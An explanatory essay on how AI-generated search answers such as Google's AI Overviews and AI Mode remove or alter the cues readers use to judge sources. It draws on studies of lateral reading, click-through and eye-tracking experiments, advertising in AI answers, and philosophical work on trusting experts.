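In one exercise, students investigated a website that claimed to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science. A search would have revealed the organisation's ties to the fossil fuel industry, but 96% of the students never learned of them. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on a popular site's homepage, which limits the value of advertising as a warning. More than half thought an anonymous Facebook video was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. The video came from Russia, and according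 to Breakstone (2025) only three students found that out.

College students similarly judged a site by its .org address, design, links and "About" page, and rarely consulted other sources (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Both groups could have searched for more information at any time, but most readers didn't normally read laterally.

### When people looked up false stories

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with American adults to test whether searching online corrects false beliefs, as advice to "look it up" assumes. They asked people to rate popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

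In the first and fifth experiments, some people searched online before judging, and a control group did not have to. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table gives the change in the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
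| 2 | Under 48 hours old | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Covid stories, under 72 hours old | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Under 72 hours old | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The rises of 2.1 and 3.0 points for true articles were not statistically significant, but all the rises for false articles were. Searching made people more believing in general. It did not help them tell true articles from false ones, which would have raised belief in the true articles and lowered belief in the false ones. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed to the right answer.

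In the three before-and-after experiments, people judged an article twice, so they may have changed their answers simply because they had thought about it again. The two experiments with control groups do not have this weakness, and they found the same effect.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the results Google returned. Aslett and colleagues counted a news site as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news outlets, scored it below 60 out of 100. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching was associated with more belief in false articles when at least a tenth of the links led to unreliable sites, but not when all the links led to highly rated sites.

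People partly determined their own results by what they typed, so this comparison is not itself an experiment. About 9% of the queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. For a false story predicting an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable result, while none that used "famine" alone did, because reliable outlets were unlikely to use the full phrase. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic or search term for which a search engine finds little credible material and fills the page with what is left.

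However, copied headlines were rare, so on these figures they account for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site. People who chose their own words also ran into such sites.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. When 104 people watched false videos about Covid, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. These viewers doubted the videos from the start, so they may have searched for reasons to reject them, and plenty of reliable material was available by then. Aslett and colleagues also used Covid stories in one of their experiments and still found that searching increased belief, so the topic alone does not explain the difference.

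The five experiments don't contradict Wineburg and McGrew, because the fact-checkers searched for the publisher, while people in the experiments had only general instructions to search for information about an article. Someone who searches for a story may find other sites that have copied it. Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality outlets often reuse each other's articles.

### Rank, agreement and familiar names

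Wineburg and McGrew describe earlier observations of more than a hundred college students, who treated sites as more reliable the higher Google placed them. But the pages at the top depend on the query, as the historian's search for "minimum wage.com" showed, so a high rank does not always indicate reliability. According to Education Week (2016), fact-checkers scanned the addresses and snippets before choosing a page, rather than trusting Google to sort pages by reliability.

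Agreement between pages is stronger evidence than rank if the pages are independent. In *On verifying the accuracy of information*, Fallis draws on the philosophers David Hume and Alvin Goldman to identify four things to consider: independent corroboration, authority, plausibility and presentation. A site that copies everything from another is as likely to repeat a false story as a true one, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't make the story more likely to be true.

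A well-known name is harder to test as a sign of reliability. People in the control groups already rated between 65% and 80% of true mainstream articles correctly, and searching usually added little. Searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets more, by 23 points in the fifth experiment. Such articles were common: even if every false article in the first experiment came from a low-quality outlet, at least 55% of the ratings of these outlets' articles would have been of true ones, excluding those the fact-checkers could not classify. A bad reputation is therefore a reason to check a story rather than proof that it is false. A name can also mislead by merely sounding familiar, as "American College of Pediatricians" did.

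### Which cues were worth keeping

The publisher's identity was the most useful thing on the page, because readers could look it up. The fact-checkers took the organisation's name from the "About" page to look it up, and ignored the description. Dates and links to original documents also give readers somewhere to start checking. Design, a .org ending, a reference list and the absence of advertisements may be associated with accuracy on some ordinary pages, but they fail on the pages where readers most need a warning. A seal from an outside body is a better sign, if the reader can confirm that the body awarded it.

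Most readers did not use the good cues well, even when they had all of them. In the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, the 5.7-point rise was a relative increase of 19%, so people accepted false articles about 30% of the time without a prompt to search and about 36% of the time with one. The researchers had picked recent and popular stories, so these figures do not apply to every kind of question. They are still a fairer standard for an AI answer than a professional fact-checker's performance, because few people read the way fact-checkers do.

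## What is lost when many sources become one answer?

Fact-checkers found out who was behind minimumwage.com by looking up a publisher's name they saw on the site. An AI answer appears under the provider's name, and the reader may not know which publisher's page a given sentence came from.

### What happens to the old cues

An AI answer removes some trust cues completely and leaves others for readers who click.

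| Cue | In ordinary searching | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Beside every result | Partly kept: a site's name may appear next to a link, or only after a tap or a hover |
| Design | On the website | Hidden behind a click |
| Ads on the page | On the website | Hidden behind a click |
| Rank | Position in the list | Removed from the answer, kept in any ordinary results below it |
| Date | Often beside the result | Usually hidden behind a click |
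| Author | Usually on the website | Hidden behind a click, unless the answer includes the name |
| Disagreement between results | In titles and snippets, or on several opened pages | Removed, unless the model reports it |
| Chance to read laterally | A new tab and a search | Kept, but the reader must first work out which publisher to look up |

Searchers saw a website's design and advertisements, and usually its authors' names, only after opening it. They had to open it to get the information, so they came across these cues without looking for them. With an AI answer, the information comes first, and opening a page is an extra step for people who want to check the answer or learn more.

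Readers who no longer see a site's design may judge no worse, because design was a poor guide to accuracy. Losing the publisher's name matters much more, because lateral reading starts from it. Readers can still look up an organisation in a new tab, but they may get another AI answer. In the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues found them for 74% of questions in 2025 but only 15% of navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular site. Readers who search for just an organisation's name will therefore usually get a plain list of links, but if they ask who funds it, they will usually see an AI answer at the top.

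Readers are least likely to notice the loss of disagreement. For *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Huang, Goyal and colleagues sent 11,000 real queries to several systems. Google's ordinary results almost always had nine or ten links on the first page, and a reader who skims that many titles may see that two sites contradict each other. An OpenAI model with web search cited a median of three sources and AI Overviews cited seven on average, but each produced a single text. Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in search results for every category of query. Some of the missing variety may have been irrelevant or wrong, but readers cannot tell what the model left out. Haim told LMU that a list of links was itself a sign of diversity, whereas an AI answer can give the impression of many views where there may be few.

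### Featured snippets and early warnings

Google answered some queries directly long before it used language models to write the answers. For a featured snippet, it copies a passage from one web page and displays it above the ordinary results, with the page's title and address. In a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), a report on a research seminar, the computer scientist Martin Potthast called direct answers of this kind a dilemma, because users gain speed and convenience but risk more errors and consider fewer possibilities before deciding. Voice search was the extreme case, since users usually heard one answer and got no hint that there were others.

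*Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) describes a snippet that embarrassed Google in 2021. Google answered the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, a language that about 40 million people speak. By answering, Google appeared to accept that one language is the ugliest. The same sentence would have looked like one website's opinion if it had appeared further down a list of links.

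A snippet keeps more cues than an AI answer does, because readers see the words of one page and can tell whose they are. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which snippets and AI Overviews disagreed on 33% of queries about baby care and pregnancy. A parent who sees the two disagree at least knows that one of them may be wrong.

Shah and Bender were responding to proposals from Google for search systems that would answer questions as an expert might. In one of their examples, a tenant facing eviction asks who can help. The relevant pages come from governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list shows the tenant what kinds of help exist, while a single composed answer may not. In another example, someone asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without realising that the right number depends on their insurance. They could notice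 this from the names of hospitals and insurers on a results page, but not from an answer with one phone number.

Some of these failures are avoidable, since a chatbot can now ask which insurer the person has. Shah and Bender also thought it clearly inadequate that a results page could show misinformation beside credible sources. But their point about range holds however capable the model is. Even if it picks the best organisation for the tenant, the tenant still does not learn which others exist.

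### Cues that an AI answer adds

Readers of an AI answer have some new cues for judging it: fluent prose, a uniform format, the presence of citations and the provider's brand.

Fluency is a doubtful sign of expertise even in people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson might judge two experts in a debate. Quick, smooth replies may mean that an expert has already thought through the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound just as good. A language model writes smoothly about almost anything, so its fluency is even weaker evidence that a particular claim is right.

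Hedging could be a better sign if models used words such as "perhaps" when the evidence was weak. Huang and colleagues counted tentative words in answers from the OpenAI model with and without web search, and in AI Overviews. These words made up 2.5% of the text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in the Overviews. The researchers conclude that search reduces hedging but preserves confident language. Their figures support the first claim better than the second, because words expressing certainty also fell, from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in the Overviews. Less hedging may also be justified when a model has just looked something up. The researchers compared the answers with those of a model working from memory, not with the cited pages, so the counts cannot show how many of the pages' cautious phrases were left out.

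A provider's good and bad answers have the same format and brand. The presence of citations is not much more informative, since it made little difference to the quality of the health answers that Agnoli and colleagues collected. Even so, experiments show that readers trust an answer more when it has references. Google's use of citations also varies by subject, and Aral and colleagues found references in only 50% of its AI answers about Covid, where a reader might particularly want them, compared with 92% of its answers to other queries.

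### Advertising in AI answers

Advertisements on a web page give readers a hint about the publisher's motives. Readers of an AI answer do not see the ads on the cited pages, but they may see ads that the AI provider has sold.

*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and promised to label them clearly. In the United States, Google also began placing ads after follow-up questions. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes one conversation in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two of the answers.

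A single response in Google's AI Mode can carry up to four ads. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) points out that this is no more than Google has shown with ordinary search results since 2016. But according to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026), Google has said that AI Mode earns less, which gives it a reason to sell more ad space there.

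Google marks ads in AI Mode with the word "Sponsored", but it is still testing how to use the label. In a September test, the ads appeared under the label but looked like a normal AI Mode response with text links (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). In an October test, Google mixed paid and unpaid products under a line that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Barry Schwartz, who reports on search engines, studied screenshots and could not tell whether the items under "All products" were paid for (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*).

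Lewandowski and colleagues found that most of the German users they tested could not reliably pick out the ads on an ordinary results page. Readers may well do worse when an ad shares the answer's typeface, layout and writing style. An ad label also covers only the paid part. None of these reports indicates that advertisers influence the unpaid text, but if they did, readers could not tell from the answer.

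### What it costs not to know the source

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then finds it in a source that is right 95% of the time on such questions. The claim is now 95% likely to be true. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the claim is 60% likely to be true. Now suppose the claim appears in an AI answer, and the reader can't tell which of the two sources it came from. If each is equally likely, the claim is 77.5% likely to be true.

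Suppose half the claims a reader sees come from a source that is right 95% of the time, and half from one that is right 60% of the time. A reader who believes every claim will be right 77.5% of the time, whether or not the sources are named. Naming them matters when the reader would act on good information but not on poor information. For example, each claim might be that a certain part will fix a broken boiler, where buying the part saves €100 if the claim is true and loses €300 if it is false. A reader who knows the source buys only when the claim comes from the better one, for an expected gain of €80 per purchase, or €40 averaged over all claims. A reader who does not know the source should still buy, since 77.5% is just above the 75% needed to break even, but gains only €10 per claim on average, three-quarters less than if the source were named.

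Several sources that agree can make up for the weakness of each one. If a claim starts at even odds and three independent sources, each right 60% of the time, all make it, the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the claim is 77% likely to be true. If two of the sources copied the third, the probability is still 60%.

Goldman proves this for any two sources, X and Y, that both assert a claim H. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of two fractions:

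P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false) × P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)

If Y always repeats X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if it repeats X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. To add weight, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or looked for flaws in X's reasoning.

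A reader who sees three links beside a sentence in an AI answer usually cannot tell whether the pages are independent. Suppose that, before the reader sees their contents, the pages are equally likely to be independent or copies. If all three make the claim, its probability is about 64%, which is closer to the 60% for copies than to the 77% for independent pages. The agreement makes copying more likely, because copies always agree and independent sources of this quality often don't.

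The number of sources on each side can also be misleading. If two independent sources that are each right 60% of the time make a claim, and one that is right 95% of the time denies it, the claim is only about 11% likely to be true. A summary that followed the majority would probably be wrong, and a reader who saw only the summary could not correct the error.

### Blackwell's theorem and the hurried reader

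In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one body of evidence is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, exactly when the second can be produced from the first without adding information about the truth. A summary computed only from a set of pages is produced this way, so it cannot be more useful than the pages to an ideal reader, one who has unlimited time and draws every correct inference.

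This half of the theorem is easy to prove. An ideal reader who has the pages could write the same summary herself and act on it, so she can't be worse off than if she had only the summary. She is often better off, because she can also use details the summary leaves out, such as which source made which claim.

The theorem does not cover every AI answer, because an answer can contain something that the reader's own set of pages lacks. A model may add something it learned in training, so *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) treats the model as a possible new source of information. The system may also retrieve pages that the reader would never have found.

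Readers also have limited time and skill. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023) describes the time and effort an ordinary search takes, from wording a query to making sense of the results page and choosing a link, along with the typing and scrolling. Many people therefore stop at the first result. Haim told LMU that these people might get a more varied picture from a short AI summary if it combines reliable sources in a balanced way.

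In the earlier example, one kind of source is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. A hurried reader who picks a page at random is right 77.5% of the time. If an AI system takes 80% of its claims from the better source and reports its sources faithfully, its answers are right 88% of the time (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). The hurried reader therefore gains by using it, but a skilled reader who always finds the better source is right more often without it, at 95%.

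The benefit shrinks when the system misreports its sources. If it turns a source's claim into its opposite one time in ten, its answers are right only 80% of the time. If it does so about one time in seven, the hurried reader would do just as well by picking a page at random. So whether she benefits depends on how well the system chooses sources and how accurately it reports them, and she can't see either.

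Real readers also gain less from the chance to check than ideal readers would. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people each did four search tasks with web search, a chatbot or both. Checking in at least one way had almost no correlation (0.03) with answering correctly. The study was small, and people may have checked more often when a question was hard, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. But the result fits the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching made people more likely to believe false articles.

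### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman's paper is about how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, in a field where the layperson has no opinion worth relying on. He argues that laypeople can have good reasons to trust one expert over another even if they cannot follow the experts' reasoning, and he discusses five kinds of evidence they might use. He was replying to philosophers who had argued that trust in experts is bound to be blind.

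A novice comparing two experts can rarely judge the technical premises of their arguments, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never manages to. An AI answer can set out both sides, but the model has written both, so the reader can't tell from the answer whether an expert failed to reply or the model left the reply out. Asking a chatbot for the strongest objection to its answer may recover some of the argument, but it won't show how the original experts would have responded to each other.

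Agreement among other experts is weaker evidence in an AI answer, because readers can count the links but usually can't tell whether the pages are independent. Goldman would not give creationists more credence than evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on the opinions of their leaders. To make that kind of judgement, a reader must know who the sources are.

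Novices can also rely on what Goldman calls meta-experts, people who assess other experts, for example by awarding degrees or professional accreditation. With an AI answer, readers usually have to open a cited page to see its author's credentials. They may instead treat the citation itself as a recommendation, though none of the conditions in Google's guide for website owners involves the author's qualifications.

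Evidence about interests and biases is often easier for a novice to get than other kinds of evidence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Readers can't allow for this difference if an AI answer gives a report's conclusion without naming its funder. They also have to consider the interests of the AI provider, which may be selling ads beside its answer.

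Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2001, ordinary people could not tell whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can also see whether the mechanic's repair worked.

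Readers who never identify the sources behind AI answers can't learn from experience which sources to trust, but they can form a view of the provider. People who use AI answers for recipes, opening hours and repairs soon find out whether the answers were right. But this experience is a poor guide to how reliable the answers are when mistakes rarely come to light, such as on whether a supplement prevents heart disease. Providers also replace their models often, so readers may be relying on their experience with a model no longer in use.

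A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that philosophers should stop looking for a solution and that novices probably cannot reliably reach a better justified judgement in such cases. If so, AI answers take away less than Goldman's list suggests. The Stanford comparison of fact-checkers and students suggests a middle position, since the fact-checkers were novices in paediatrics and all ten still identified the more reliable medical organisation. They relied mainly on evidence about interests and on other people's assessments, which they found by looking up the organisation's name.

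### Whom the reader is trusting

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. This vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. The paper compares it to the way pedestrians walk through a crowd. They trust strangers not to bump into them, but keep a half-conscious eye on where everyone is going and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

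People can be vigilant about the source of a claim or about its content. A good source must be competent, meaning it has true information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. Both can vary with the subject and the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan's word on Japanese prints is generally good, but less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the source instead. AI answers encourage this because the same company's name appears on an answer about pancakes and on one about drug doses.

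Vigilance towards content means checking a claim against what one already believes. It needs no information about the source, so readers can still do it with an AI answer. But people tend to search for things they know little about, which leaves them little to check against. When a claim does conflict with their beliefs, they have to decide whether to reject the claim or revise what they believe. Sperber and colleagues describe a listener who thinks a man called Gil is in his early twenties until Gil says he is 29. The listener accepts the correction because Gil knows his own age. The listener would have less reason to do so if a third person had guessed Gil's age. Someone who reads a surprising claim in an AI answer often can't tell whether it comes from a source who knows or one who is guessing.

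Sperber and colleagues also argue that most communication is honest partly because vigilant audiences make dishonesty less rewarding. If readers stop seeing who wrote the pages behind an answer, publishers have less to fear from losing readers' trust. Publishers then need the system to select their pages, so their honesty depends more on whether the system can detect dishonesty.

A reader who accepts an AI answer relies on the writers of the source pages to be right, the system to choose good pages and report them accurately, and the provider to run the system in the reader's interest. The provider is usually the only one of these the reader can name without clicking. This fits Haim's view that attention may shift from sources to providers. He thinks providers are responsible for their answers, but expects AI answers to remain intermediaries between readers and the people who vouch for the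 information.

Trusting an intermediary can be reasonable. In the example above, a hurried reader who believes a system that is right 88% of the time does better than she would alone. But it is hard for her to know whether the system is right 88% of the time or, say, 70%, which would leave her worse off than picking pages at random. To tell 88% from 80% with reasonable confidence, she would have to independently check more than 150 answers. Few people will ever check that many, and they still couldn't tell from a system's average which answers were wrong.

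## Do readers still look at the sources?

A reader normally has to open a source to check an AI answer against it, and few people do. Chapekis and colleagues looked at what the 900 people in their Pew panel did after each of 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025.

| Next action | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
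| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not on the page.

These categories are approximate. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, between ten days and six weeks after people had seen them, and some pages had probably changed. They counted a click on a cited source only if the next address matched one of the first three links in the Overview, so they missed clicks on links further down the list. They counted a session as ended if someone left the browser for at least five seconds, which could include switching briefly to another program.

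Overviews appear more often on long queries and questions, and people might click less after such queries anyway. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an action. They included the presence of an Overview, the query's length, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. The coefficient for an Overview was −0.68 for clicking on a result, so the odds of a click on a short keyword query were roughly half as high when an Overview appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The coefficient for ending the session was 0.47, which means the odds were about 1.6 times as high with an Overview.

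The gap in clicks narrowed as queries got longer. When a query began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 times as high with an Overview as without one. People who asked questions were more likely to end the session even when no Overview appeared.

The regression does not show that Overviews caused any of this. Google decides which queries get an Overview, and it may favour those that need only a short answer. "Boiling point of ethanol" and "cheap hotels in Lisbon" are about the same length and neither is phrased as a question, but only the second requires a visit to another site. If Google shows more Overviews for the first kind, results pages with Overviews will get fewer clicks even if nobody reads the Overviews. Google dismissed Pew's findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a trade publication on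 digital marketing.

### Hiding the Overviews

An experiment can solve this problem by deciding at random who sees an Overview. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did so with a Chrome extension. They recruited Americans who regularly used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and found them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The extension assigned each of the 1,065 participants to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. The extension removed any Overview for another 374 and moved the results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

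Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have clicked more to please the researchers. The extension also recorded when it had hidden an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the groups on searches where Google had tried to show one. On the other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews alone caused the difference in clicks.

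*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports, in figures revised in June 2026, that when an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches, those with no such click, by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change.

According to PPC Land, people made 0.37 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.62 without it. The share of zero-click searches, which end without a visit to another site, was 73% with the Overview and 54% without it. So out of every 100 searches with an Overview, 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and the Overview accounts for another 19, or about a quarter of the 73 zero-click searches. Zero-click searches are therefore a poor measure of what AI answers have changed. They were common in the United States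 before Overviews became widespread, and their overall share rose from 60% in 2024 to 68% in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026).

Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that links inside the Overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. Pew's 1% is a share of page visits, so the two figures can't be compared directly. On pages with Overviews, Pew's panel clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. Cited sources therefore received about one click in nine, which roughly agrees with the ProMarket figure. People who click a link on a page with an Overview usually choose an ordinary search result.

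### Position and type of query

Google put more than 87% of the Overviews at the top of the page, and almost all of the effect came from these. Hiding a top Overview raised clicks by 88%, while hiding one further down made no measurable difference. The first search result gained the most. According to an April draft of the paper, this result received 0.12 clicks per search below a top Overview and 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview.

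In the April draft, people who saw an Overview lower on the page made 0.68 clicks per search, compared with 0.32 for those who saw one at the top. This fits the older experiments on ranking, in which students favoured whatever link was at the top. But Google chose the positions, and it may place Overviews lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway, so the comparison cannot show that moving an Overview down would restore the clicks.

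The effect also depended on what people were looking for. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search on informational queries, which made up 71% of searches. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but had far fewer of these searches to analyse.

People who trusted AI were not clearly more affected by Overviews. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. According to the April draft, hiding Overviews added 0.19 clicks per search for people who gave a rating below 4 and 0.27 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was significantly larger among people who felt comfortable using AI tools and among those over 37. If misplaced trust were the main reason people clicked less when Overviews were shown, one would expect trust to make a clearer difference,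 although a single rating is a crude measure of trust.

### What people thought of the search

After two weeks, people who had lost the Overviews and people who had kept them both gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. They also rated the quality of its information and the ease of finding it almost identically. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told the podcast host Eric Seufert that an Overview might make each search slightly more convenient without anyone remembering it two weeks later. The survey also asked only for people's impressions, and people can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer if they believe it.

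People in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings in the survey than the control group did. They rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, the quality of information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. They also made 0.36 clicks to other sites per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the control group. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so the gap in clicks per question may be larger.

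Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because many people in that group dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed a second extension that forced Google to show plain links. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so the survey probably understates how unpopular it was. But the extension imposed AI Mode on every search, including searches for a website's address. People who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may like it much better.

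### Limits of the experiment

All the participants were in the United States and used a desktop computer. The effect could be different on a phone, where an Overview takes up more of the screen. The sample was smaller than the 1,500 people Agarwal and Sen (2026) had planned for in their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. However, they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks, and the change they found was much bigger.

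The main experiment lasted two weeks, which is a short time to study a habit. The researchers then swapped the groups, so that people who had been seeing Overviews lost them and the others got them back. Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants had kept the extension and that the results were similar. Sen thought the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past Overviews, or grow if Google moves towards AI Mode. The experiment also ended before Google made the links in its AI answers more prominent.

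### Are the remaining clicks better?

Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has argued that Overviews lead to "higher-quality clicks" from people who stay longer on the sites they visit and are more likely to buy something (reported by PPC Land, July 2025). On this view, websites mostly lose visitors who would have glanced at the page and left.

The field experiment made it possible to test whether Overviews mainly prevent poor clicks. If they do, hiding them should bring those clicks back and lower the average quality. Suppose that 20% of the clicks people make despite an Overview end in a quick exit, and that 50% of the clicks it prevents would have ended that way. The prevented clicks make up about 40% of all clicks made when Overviews are hidden, so 32% of clicks would then end in a quick exit (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50%), well above the 20% when Overviews are shown.

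Agarwal and Sen measured how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups, so the prevented visits seem to have been about as engaged as the others. This counts against the claim about longer visits. The researchers did not measure purchases, so the claim about buying remains untested.

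Longer visits would also not show that readers were judging sources, because someone who spends two minutes on a page may be checking a claim from the Overview or just reading a recipe.

### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether people look at a source without clicking on it. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 36 people at a university in Melbourne as they used copies of Google results pages. Each person completed ten tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. They spent an average of 27.3 seconds looking at the AI Overview and 14.8 seconds looking at the ten ranked results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words.

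The first result lost the most viewing time. It received 9%, roughly what the fourth or fifth result used to get, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages that had only ranked links. The two studies had different participants and page designs, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is consistent with the loss of clicks that Agarwal and Sen found for the same result.

How people split their time also varied with the task. When they needed to recall or look up a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the Overview and 13.5 on the results. When they needed to understand a subject, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. People may rely less on an Overview when one short answer is not enough.

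Allawati and colleagues removed the source links from the Overviews because the links did not work with their equipment. Their study shows that Overviews draw attention away from the ranked results, but it could not measure whether readers look at the sources an Overview cites. The missing links may also have affected what people said about trust. Of the 33 who answered a written question, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the Overview, and 6 saw no difference or gave mixed answers. Four complained that the Overview did not cite its sources, but only the laboratory copies lacked citations.

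Eight people mentioned the need to check the Overview, and some said they compared it with the results below. The titles and snippets may be enough for this comparison, and click records would not show a check made without clicking.

### Searching a single newspaper

People opened cited sources far more often on *The Washington Post*'s website. In October and November 2024, the newspaper tested AI answers in an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched its archive. All of them saw an ordinary list of articles, and 10,922, chosen at random, also saw, above the list, an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*.

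About 14% of newspaper archive searches with an AI answer led directly to a cited article, compared with 1% of visits in Pew's Google data. The 14% includes cited articles that readers opened from the ordinary list, but the purpose of the visit probably explains more of the difference. People who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read an article, whereas many people who ask Google a question want only the answer. About 21% of archive searches ended the session whether or not readers saw an AI answer, while Pew found a gap of ten percentage points on Google.

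Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). In the Google experiment, Overviews did not lead people to search more.

Lee and colleagues' main finding is that readers with AI answers encountered more varied news. They measured variety with the effective number of topics, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and p is the share of a reader's news on each topic. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4, while someone who gives one topic 70% and three others 10% each scores about 2.6. The average was 4.58 for readers without AI answers and 5.55 for readers with them. The ten most popular topics' share of what readers saw also fell from 41% to 37%. Yet readers had more in common, because the answers brought widely read topics to people who would not have opened an article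 about them.

In these figures, every answer shown on the screen counts as news the reader consumed, even if the reader didn't read it. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' news was no more varied with AI answers than without them.

The experiment cannot show how well readers judge sources, because every article came from the same newspaper. Readers had no unreliable publisher to avoid and could not use the publisher's name to choose between articles. A system that searches the whole web might also broaden the topics people read about while drawing on only a few publishers, or on poor ones.

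### What a missing click means

Readers who don't open a source may be trusting an answer they should have checked, may have asked something that needed no check, or may have given up. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review recordings and logs of complete search sessions. The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful and 46.8% as unsuccessful. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the failure rate in everyday searching is probably lower. But the judges worked from behaviour, such as whether the person read the page or had to rephrase the query, so a search would probably have counted as successful if the person read a wrong answer, believed it and left.

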